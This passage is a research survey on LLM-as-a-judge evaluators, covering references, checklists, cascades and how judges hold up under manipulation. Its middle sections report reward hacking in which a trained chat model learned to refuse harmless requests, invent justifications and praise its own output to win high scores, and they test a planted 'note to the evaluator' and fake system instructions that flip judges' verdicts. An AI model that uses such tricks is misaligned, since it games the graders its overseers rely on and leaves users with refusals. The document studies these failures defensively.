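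A judge can also fail by disregarding its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges whether a response matched the reference. Half of the responses did, so guessing would score 50%. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was right 98.5% of the time with the correct references. With answers taken at random from other questions as references, its accuracy fell to 49.8%, and it often rejected responses that matched the reference exactly.

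These results seem to contradict those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges followed wrong references too readily. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues used more obvious errors. They often put an absurd answer next to a well-known fact, while Krumdick and colleagues made small changes to worked solutions. The judges in Lee and colleagues' study ignored references less often when the replacement was plausible or the fact was one that changes quickly. So a judge seems to follow its reference unless the reference clearly conflicts with what it learned in training.

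Rejecting an absurd reference counted as an error in this test, but a developer who wants to know which answers are true might welcome it. Rejecting a reference does harm when the reference is right and the judge has learned something false or outdated.

Reasoning helped some judges follow the reference. On the same science questions with random replacements, Qwen3-30B scored 49.3% without thinking and 85.2% with it. Asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought increased its loss of accuracy on these questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. So even matching an answer to a reference may take some reasoning when the reference conflicts with what the judge already knows.

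### Checklists

A checklist replaces the question "is this response good?" with several narrower ones. Subramanian used six general yes/no items, covering correctness, the final answer, instructions, completeness, focus and refusals. Claude Haiku 5.5 added three to six items for each prompt. The decision model judged each response separately, and its score was the average of the log-odds,

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

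where $p_i$ is the probability of "yes" on item $i$ and $m$ is the number of items. An item with a probability of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 subtracts 4.6, so a single clear failure lowers the score a lot.

Checklists mostly helped the weaker models. They raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points for four of these models on LLMBar, and by 11 to 14 points for four on RewardBench 2. For the five strongest models, the checklist was significantly better than a plain choice in only one case, Perplexity's Decider on RM-Bench (by 6.9 points). Subramanian concludes that checklists make up for small models' weakness at comparing two responses but give strong models little they don't already have.

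A checklist can replace reasoning only if its items contain the results of that reasoning. Checklists did not significantly improve any decision model on JudgeBench, where the difficulty is finding out which answer is correct. Subramanian had told Haiku not to solve the problem when it wrote the checklist, so an item such as "every calculation in the response is correct" left the judge to do all the calculation. The fact lists that Fox and colleagues used for medical notes worked better because another model call had already worked out the facts.

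Checklists are cheap, with Haiku's part costing $0.16 per 1,000 prompts, but using Haiku as the judge is cheap too. On JudgeBench, Kev-4B with a checklist was about as accurate as Haiku giving a direct verdict, and cost about the same.

### Rubrics and worked examples on harder pairs

On RewardBench's Safety pairs, a rubric beat thinking. Jayarao and colleagues tried the same aids on the two other difficult categories, with references written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There, no aid came close to thinking for the 1.7B and 4B models:

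| Setup | Chat Hard, 1.7B | Chat Hard, 4B | Reasoning, 1.7B | Reasoning, 4B | Computation for 4B on Reasoning (direct = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 46.6% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 77.1% | 1.00 |
| Seven examples | 52.1% | 69.4% | 66.1% | 79.2% | 8.74 |
| Rubric | 49.7% | 68.9% | 63.4% | 78.5% | 1.26 |
| Reference | 49.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 1.55 |
| Thinking | 60.1% | 78.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% | 2.45 |

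The 0.6B model did slightly better on Chat Hard with examples than with thinking, but it stayed below 50% either way.

The reference was the best aid on mathematics and code, but it closed less than half of the 4B model's gap to thinking. Subramanian's references closed most of the gap on JudgeBench. One likely reason for the difference is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an older model without a thinking mode, so more of its references may have been wrong. References also seem to work less well on code, which makes up about two thirds of RewardBench's Reasoning pairs. Finally, Subramanian's judges only had to say whether an answer matched the reference, while these judges had to decide which response was better overall.

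Rubrics and examples each added at most 4 points on mathematics and code, although the 4B model gained around 9 points from each on Chat Hard. This may be because they can show the judge what to look for but don't show whether a particular step in a proof is valid.

Examples can also bias the verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only how many of the judge's examples had the label "yes". Too many "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the model under test by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. Too many "no" examples did not distort the results comparably. The experiment used only one judge, but balancing the labels and averaging the results over several sets of examples is an easy remedy.

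Human-graded examples can, however, supply what reasoning can't, such as the unwritten standard that probably lay behind the essay scores in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested a similar problem in grading search results, where a separate program contains the grading rules for each topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised agreement with the human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, probably because they showed where the assessors drew the line between grades.

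## Do judges hold up when the text is written to sway them?

A judge that does well on ordinary text can fail badly on text written to win its approval, whether by a person or by a model trained to do so. Reasoning gives only partial protection. In the main training experiment, judges without reasoning came to reward outputs that a stronger judge scored badly, while the better judges with reasoning came to reward outputs that deceived the stronger judge too. When the text included a simple note addressed to the judge, models differed far more from one another in how well they resisted it than GPT-5.6 with reasoning differed from GPT-5.6 without it.

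### Why a good test score can mislead

A judge's error rate on a fixed test may not apply once a model is trained against that judge, because training changes the texts being judged. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of the incorrect answers in a test, mostly ones that end with a confident claim to have checked the result. A model that is rewarded for every accepted answer will gradually learn to end all its answers that way. The judge hasn't changed, but it now accepts most of the model's wrong answers.

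Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The judge saw a problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward came from its probabilities of "Yes" and "No", with no written reasoning. These are the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps against three judges from the same family:

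| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before → after | Answers that were correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The 3B judge had seemed fairly accurate before training, when it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 84% of the time. The 7B judge was harder to fool, but the model trained with it still didn't get better at mathematics. The judge only partly explains this, because training the same small model on the known answers produced no clear gain either. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points in accuracy from the known answers, and no more than 4 from any judge.

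The 7B judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge that wrote out the sum would probably have noticed the error, but Wang did not test one.

Judges can pass far more answers than are correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

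Prompt optimization can exploit a judge without any model training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer that wrapped every explanation in stock phrases the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though their substance didn't change.

### Training against judges with and without reasoning

The most direct evidence on reasoning comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their experiment had three stages:

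1. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, using high reasoning effort. The researchers treated its scores as correct and called it the gold-standard judge.
2. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then got rewards for scoring close to it.
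3. They trained three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) to earn high scores from one of the small judges. The gold judge, which played no part in this training, then scored the chat models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

Nearly all the chat models learned to score close to the maximum with the judge they trained against. When that judge was a non-reasoning model of any size, the gold judge's scores eventually fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With larger judges, those scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalizing the chat model for drifting too far from its original behaviour did not prevent the fall.

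With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100) would not have predicted these outcomes:

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold judge's scores for the chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
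| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only with rewards | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge first | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge first | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Chat models trained against the 4B judge that imitated the gold judge scored far better than those trained against the 14B non-reasoning judge, even though the 4B judge agreed with the gold judge less often. Reasoning alone did not protect a judge, because the chat models also exploited reasoning judges that had not been trained on the gold judge's reasoning. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that imitated short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, allowed severe reward hacking. A version that averaged 200 tokens did better, and the main version, which averaged 982, did best.

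### What the high scores were worth

When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs, they found that Llama-3.1-8B had learned to deceive the gold judge. It declined harmless requests, invented a justification, and added text praising its own response. All 100 or so outputs they inspected used this strategy. The judges already had instructions to give very poor marks to text crafted to win a high score, and adding warnings about this specific pattern did not help. In one published example, the gold judge accepted the invented justification in its reasoning, found nothing adversarial in the response, and gave it a 9.

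The deception also worked on a judge that had no role in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder practical requests. A second Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. On the hard requests, GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer first and explain its assessment before giving a verdict, so written reasoning did not prevent the deception either.

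Reasoning therefore seems to have removed the weaknesses that only the small judge had, but not those it shared with the gold judge. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning could have this effect, since the small judge would copy its weaknesses along with its strengths. Liu and colleagues present the reasoning judges as more effective for training, which is true if the goal is a high score from the gold judge, but not if the goal is a useful response, since a user who asks for an essay may get a refusal.

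Another study suggests that judges that reason aren't always better for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that only answer with judges that think first, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A separate gold judge rated a 4-billion-parameter chat model highest when it was trained with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. The two studies may be compatible, because the second reports the best points reached during training, while the collapse in the first came later. A developer who stops training early may get good results from a large judge without reasoning. Knowing when to stop requires a check that the training judge doesn't influence, and Liu and colleagues' results show that a second language model may not be enough, so a person also has to read the outputs.

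### A note to the evaluator

A writer who can't train against a judge can still address it directly. Subramanian took 300 pairs from JudgeBench and LLMBar and appended a short note to the wrong response, telling the evaluator that the response had been verified and deserved to win. The prompt told every judge to ignore such claims. The last column shows how many of a judge's correct verdicts the note reversed:

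| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 (decision model) | 74.6% | 3.4% |
| Jev (decision model) | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | 79.7% | 49.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6, medium effort | 93.1% | 1.1% |
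| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | 65.6% | 77.3% |

The note reversed 0–4.7% of correct verdicts for five of the fourteen decision models and 16.7–49.0% for the other nine. So a judge can resist this kind of note without writing out its reasoning. The four frontier generative judges were hard to sway whether or not they reasoned. The only direct test of reasoning was on GPT-5.6, where the difference between 2.3% and 1.1% is about three verdicts and could easily be chance. Subramanian did not run the note test with thinking on for Qwen3.5-4B, the most vulnerable judge, so it is unknown whether reasoning would help it.

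Neither accuracy nor size explains well why some models were easier to sway than others. Mercury-Decide was the most accurate decision model on LLMBar but also the easiest to sway. DReX-Max, Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef all have 27 billion parameters, but the note reversed 0.0%, 4.7% and 17.7% of their correct verdicts, respectively. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, though the study didn't test this.

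Some judges treated the note as a reason for suspicion. Haiku's accuracy on these pairs rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note present. The test is somewhat lenient because the note was always on the wrong response, so a judge that rejected every response with such a note would get a perfect score. A writer who knew that a judge distrusted the note could attach it to a competitor's good answer. The test also used one fixed note, so a low rate doesn't show that a judge would withstand a model trained to exploit it.

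Asking the judge narrower questions often helped. With a checklist for each response, the note reversed only 4.9% of Jev's correct verdicts and 19.8% of Mercury-Decide's. But the checklist made DReX-Max more vulnerable to a different insertion, a fake system instruction, which reversed 21.7% of its correct verdicts, up from 5.1% without the checklist.

Another defence is to screen responses for such text before judging them. Brief thinking may not improve the screening. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model detected attacks better without thinking than with a small thinking budget or low effort.

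### Fake citations and angry answers

Writers can also change how an answer looks without addressing the judge. In earlier tests by Jayarao and colleagues, reasoning made a small judge less sensitive to the order and length of the answers, but it helped GPT-5.6 little when Subramanian changed citations and tone. When Subramanian added a made-up book reference to the worse answer, GPT-5.6 kept 67% of its verdicts without reasoning and 71% with it. Rewriting the better answer in an angry tone left only 9% of verdicts unchanged without reasoning and 14% with it.

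GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, both with thinking, compared the rewrites with the originals and judged that most of the angry ones kept the substance. But a user might reasonably prefer a polite answer to an angry one, so some of the changes in judgment may not be errors. Such cues also don't reliably help the answer that contains them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), when a fabricated citation in an answer changed the verdict, the change went against that answer 89% of the time.

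### Showing the judge how the answer came about

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer has to decide whether the judge should see this reasoning, which is separate from the judge's own. The model's reasoning could help the judge spot a mistake, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, compared both arrangements. The judges gave direct verdicts throughout and wrote no reasoning of their own. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all 500 answers, first when the judge saw only the answer and then when it also saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning:

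| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% → 65.8% | 3.6% → 1.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.6% → 57.2% | 1.4% → 1.4% | 54.0% → 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% → 22.0% | 2.6% → 4.0% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6% → 18.0% | 2.0% → 5.8% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0% → 5.8% | 2.2% → 10.2% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

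The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers when the reasoning was included. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers, and the extra errors they caught outweighed the right answers they newly rejected. A chain of reasoning can be coherent even if it builds on an early mistake, and a judge that lacks the relevant fact has little besides that coherence to judge by.

The strong judges' advantage disappeared when a better model wrote the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were right 46.4% of the time. With these answers, the share of all answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted rose from 6.2% to 33.8%, and GPT-4o's share rose from 9.2% to 46.8%. Claude's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. A judge's reliability may therefore depend on how capable it is compared with the model it judges.

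The size of the effect is uncertain. The prompt told judges to reply "certain" only if they were sure the answer was right, so some of the changes reflect a shift in confidence rather than in opinion. In a separate experiment on the same dataset, again with Qwen3-8B as both writer and judge, wrong acceptances rose only from 26.9% to 30.9%.

Seeing the reasoning can also appear to make a judge better when most of the answers are right. On easy mathematics problems, where Qwen3-8B got 94% right, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it then accepted 99% of the answers. On a small set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

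To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of them instead of 48.6%, and Qwen3-8B accepted 61.0% instead of 91.0%. The statements had a smaller effect when they came at the end of the reasoning. So the judges relied partly on how smoothly the reasoning read, which a writer can improve without making the answer more accurate.

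*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found a similar weakness when a user disputes a model's answer. Models accepted the user's answer more often when it came with a full argument than with a shortened one or none, whether or not the argument was correct. Training a model with such a judge may teach it to write persuasive reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer, a risk that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. When only the final answer matters, hiding the reasoning from a weak judge removes this source of influence with no drawback.

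## Can a cheap judge tell when to call in a reasoning one?

A cheap judge can often tell when to call in a reasoning one. The better decision models usually have low confidence when they are wrong, so a developer can accept their confident verdicts and send only the rest to a reasoning judge. On several benchmarks, this approach matched the reasoning judge or came within three points of it, at roughly 20–75% of the cost. It rarely did much better than the reasoning judge alone, because the two judges tend to make the same mistakes.

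### How a cascade works

This arrangement is called a cascade. It handles each item as follows:

1. The cheap judge returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without reasoning. For a pair, it usually judges both orders, and the cascade averages the probabilities.
2. The most probable verdict becomes the provisional one, and its probability is the confidence, $q$.
3. If $q$ is at least some threshold $\tau$, the provisional verdict stands.
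4. Otherwise the reasoning judge evaluates the item from scratch, without seeing the first verdict, and its verdict stands.

If the cascade keeps a share $k$ of the cheap verdicts, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,b_{\text{esc}}, \qquad \text{cost per item} = c + (1-k)\,g$$

Here $a_{\text{kept}}$ is the cheap judge's accuracy on the kept items, and $b_{\text{esc}}$ is the reasoning judge's accuracy on the escalated ones. A verdict from the cheap judge costs $c$, and a verdict from the reasoning judge on an escalated item costs $g$ on average.

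Li and colleagues used Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 at low effort as the second. They had 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, a benchmark that asks whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the items divided like this:

| | Share of items | Jev's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 77.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Escalated | 22.8% | 67.7% | 75.0% |

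The cascade kept Jev's judgments on 77.2% of items, which were 94.7% accurate, and escalated the other 22.8% to GPT-6, which was 75.0% accurate on them. This gives an overall accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 88.5% for Jev alone and 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. The cascade cost 33% as much as GPT-6 alone, even though it escalated only 23% of items, mainly because those items cost more than average to judge.

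Subtracting the reasoning judge's own accuracy from the cascade's leaves

$$k\,(a_{\text{kept}} - b_{\text{kept}})$$

where $b_{\text{kept}}$ is the reasoning judge's accuracy on the kept items. So a cascade can beat its second judge only if the cheap judge is the more accurate of the two on the items it keeps. Here the difference is 0.772 × 0.3, or about 0.2 points.

### Why calibration matters

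A threshold works only if the judge's errors tend to have lower confidence than its correct verdicts. Good calibration also lets a developer read the confidence as a probability of being right, and so work out where the threshold should be. If a wrong verdict costs $v$ and the reasoning judge is right with probability $b$, escalating is worthwhile when

$$v\,(b - q) > g$$

Suppose a wrong verdict costs \$1, a reasoning verdict costs \$0.01, and the reasoning judge is right 95% of the time. The cascade should escalate any item where the cheap judge's confidence is below 0.94. But if the cheap judge's confidence is 0.97 on items where it is right only 80% of the time, the cascade will keep verdicts that it should have escalated.

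Subramanian measured calibration error on pairwise choices:

| Judge | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.019 |
| DReX-Max | 0.024 |
| d1-ultra | 0.030 |
| Perplexity's Decider | 0.038 |
| Kev-4B | 0.058 |
| Clef | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.6, medium effort | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.087 |

The best decision models were better calibrated than the generative judges, which had to write their probabilities as text. The comparison with the two reasoning judges is rough, because their figures come from about 1,500 verdicts and the others from about 4,800.

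Kev-4B was about as well calibrated as Haiku, but its confidence predicted its errors poorly on JudgeBench, with an AUROC of 0.63–0.66. Across five benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.71–0.88 for Jev and 0.71–0.90 for the Decider.

Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. The best factor made Jev's probabilities more extreme on RewardBench and less extreme on JudgeBench and HaluEval. On new items, the correction improved the probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on the other two benchmarks.

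Some strong generative judges would be poor at deciding when to call in a reasoning judge because they are often confident when wrong. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 68% of its errors, compared with 25% for GPT-6 and 12% for Jev.

### Matching Opus on LLMBar

Subramanian had decision models judge each item first and escalate some items to Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. Subramanian used 30% of the prompts to find the lowest escalation threshold that kept the cascade within a point of Opus, then tested the cascade on the rest. The table also shows what the cascade would have scored if it had escalated the same share of items at random.

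| First judge and benchmark | First judge alone | Opus alone | Escalated | Cascade | Random escalation | Cost (Opus = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider, LLMBar | 90.0% | 91.7% | 17% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 21% |
| Jev, LLMBar | 87.5% | 91.7% | 10% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 15% |
| Decider, JudgeBench | 81.5% | 94.4% | 41% | 91.5% | 86.7% | 43% |
| Jev, JudgeBench | 81.5% | 94.4% | 60% | 92.3% | 89.2% | 62% |
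| Kev-4B, LLMBar | 78.2% | 91.7% | 80% | 91.0% | 88.9% | 83% |
| Decider, RewardBench 2 | 81.1% | 90.5% | 6% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 8% |
| Jev, RewardBench 2 | 82.0% | 90.5% | 0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 2% |

JudgeBench is a better test than LLMBar of whether confidence predicts errors, even though the Decider's LLMBar result looks the most impressive. On LLMBar, the Decider was already within 1.7 points of Opus, which is about five pairs in a test set of roughly 290, while the gap on JudgeBench was 12.9 points. The cascade closed 10 of those 12.9 points by escalating 41% of the pairs, and escalating the same share at random would have closed about 5.

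With Kev-4B as the first judge, the cascade had to escalate 80% of LLMBar items to get close to Opus, so it saved little. A first judge is only useful if it gets most items right and has low confidence on the rest.

The threshold failed on RewardBench 2 because the items used to set it were easier than the test items. As a result, Jev's cascade escalated no items and scored 8.5 points lower than Opus. Subramanian concludes that setting a threshold requires a few hundred labelled items from the intended task.

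### Setting the threshold cautiously

About 100 labels may be enough with a stricter rule. Li and colleagues ran both judges on a labelled sample and recorded, for each item, whether the cascade did better than GPT-6 alone ($d_i = 1$), worse ($-1$) or the same (0). A simple rule takes the cheapest threshold whose average loss is at most two points. Their safer rule requires even a pessimistic estimate to stay within that limit:

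$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar d$ is the average, $s_d$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of labelled items. In one sample of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 made the cascade lose two pairs that GPT-6 got right. That passes the simple rule, but the pessimistic estimate is a loss of 4.3 points, so the safer rule moved the threshold up to 0.95.

In simulations, the simple rule's threshold lost more than two points in 40–50% of samples. The safer rule's threshold lost that much in about 5% of samples, and in under 1% when RewardBench and JudgeBench had separate thresholds.

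Li and colleagues then tested cascades on pairs they had not used to set the thresholds. The first two rows below use the simple rule. The last two come from a live test of the safer rule on new tasks, with a plan fixed in advance. PPE is a benchmark that pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt.

| Pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost (GPT-6 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
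| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers by Claude (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The live cascade matched GPT-6 exactly on both tasks, although Jev alone was 10 to 24 points behind. To do so, it escalated a large share of the pairs to GPT-6. Over the two tasks together, it cost a quarter less than GPT-6 alone but saved almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds per pair against 1.91.

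The cascade's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench may not be real. For part of that benchmark, a team member reviewed the 29 pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, without seeing the labels or verdicts. They agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on 5, and couldn't decide on 7. So GPT-6 seems to lose points for some correct verdicts because the official labels are wrong, which makes the cascade look better by comparison.

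Confidence is also a poor guide to errors on some kinds of text. Among Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer in a pair was the more elaborately written one, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right only 54–56% of the time when asked to spot false statements in general chatbot answers without a source to check against, yet their average confidence was above 0.9. Jev's confidence on that task was no better than chance at picking out its errors, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

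### Abstaining with a guarantee

Some methods replace a tested threshold with a mathematical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) introduced cascades of judges whose accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user chooses. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a method for a single judge, which abstains when it is too uncertain.

SCOPE averages the judge's probabilities over both orders to get $\bar p$, the probability that response A is better, and measures uncertainty as entropy:

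$$s = -\bigl[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\bigr]$$

Entropy is highest at $\bar p = 0.5$ and falls steadily as $\bar p$ moves towards 0 or 1. Ranking pairs by entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the confidence that Li and colleagues used after averaging. What SCOPE adds is its way of choosing the cut-off. The user picks a maximum error rate $\alpha$, and SCOPE takes the loosest cut-off that satisfies

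$$\text{errors accepted} \le \alpha \times \text{verdicts accepted} - 1$$

on a labelled calibration set. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and 200 accepted verdicts, it allows 19 errors, not 20. The spare error is a margin for the next, unseen pair.

The guarantee is that an accepted verdict will be wrong, meaning only that it disagrees with the label, with a probability of at most $\alpha$. This assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable, so shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical properties. New kinds of prompts can break this assumption, and so can a model trained to produce responses the judge prefers. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so a judge could meet a 10% limit with an error rate of 3% on chat and 25% on mathematics.

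Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on three sets of 2,000 pairs. With a 10% limit, average error rates stayed just below 10% for all four judges, but the judges abstained a lot:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% accepted | 59% accepted | 43% accepted |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% accepted | 94% accepted | 58% accepted |

With a 5% limit on MT-Bench, the 7B judge accepted under 2% of the pairs and the 70B judge about 7%. The guarantee doesn't make a weak judge useful, because nearly all the pairs still have to go to another judge. If that is a reasoning judge, the guarantee doesn't cover its verdicts.

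Training can use a similar division of labour. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends a pair to a stronger judge when a fast reward model is uncertain about it. The stronger judge generalizes better to unfamiliar text.

### Deciding before the first verdict

A router chooses between the judges before either gives a verdict. RACER, a router built by Zhang and colleagues, decides whether a Qwen3 judge should turn on thinking for a given pair of responses. A small neural network takes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and both responses, and outputs a probability of using reasoning.

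The basic objective is to get as many verdicts right as possible within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

Here $\pi$ is the router, $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the number of tokens used, scaled so that a verdict without reasoning counts as 1. A budget of $C = 4$ allows an average of four times as many tokens as a verdict without reasoning.

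A router that meets its budget in training may exceed it on new data if reasoning takes longer there. RACER therefore prepares for the worst mix of data within a set distance of the training data:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde\rho \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[c] \le C$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every reweighting $\tilde\rho$ of the training examples whose KL divergence from the original data, a measure of how different two distributions are, is at most $\delta$. In practice, examples with poor results get extra weight. For accuracy, an example's weight is proportional to $e^{(\bar r - r_i)/\tau}$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\tau$ now controls the strength of the reweighting. At $\tau = 1$, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one. For the budget,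 examples that use more tokens get extra weight in the same way. Training alternates between improving the router and adjusting a penalty on tokens to keep it within the budget.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two guards separately. When reasoning took less compute on the new data than in training, the guard on accuracy gave the best results. When it took more, only the guard on compute kept the router within its budget, and accuracy fell. Neither guard can prepare the router for a kind of question missing from the training data, since reweighting only changes the mix of existing examples.

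They trained RACER on about 40,000 pairs and compared it with three earlier routers on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with a budget of 4. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the cost:

| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2%, 3.6 | 71.6%, 3.4 | 69.4%, 3.8 | 71.3%, 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8%, 3.4 | 84.3%, 2.7 | 84.7%, 3.4 | 84.1%, 2.5 |
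| Qwen3-8B | 90.0%, 3.9 | 88.9%, 3.4 | 88.2%, 4.1 | 86.8%, 2.6 |

RACER was the most accurate method at every judge size, by 0.6 to 1.1 points over the next best method. It also used more compute than the runner-up for the 1.7B and 8B judges. The 4B judge gives the clearest comparison, because RACER gained 1.1 points there with the same compute. RACER also did better than turning on reasoning equally often for randomly chosen pairs, so it picked out pairs where reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a cascade that uses the judge's own confidence.

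### The objection: judges make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that a cascade needs a second judge that is right where the first is wrong, and that LLM judges mostly don't meet this condition. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of their seven graded panels, 84 in all, and checked how their three reasoning judges ruled on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

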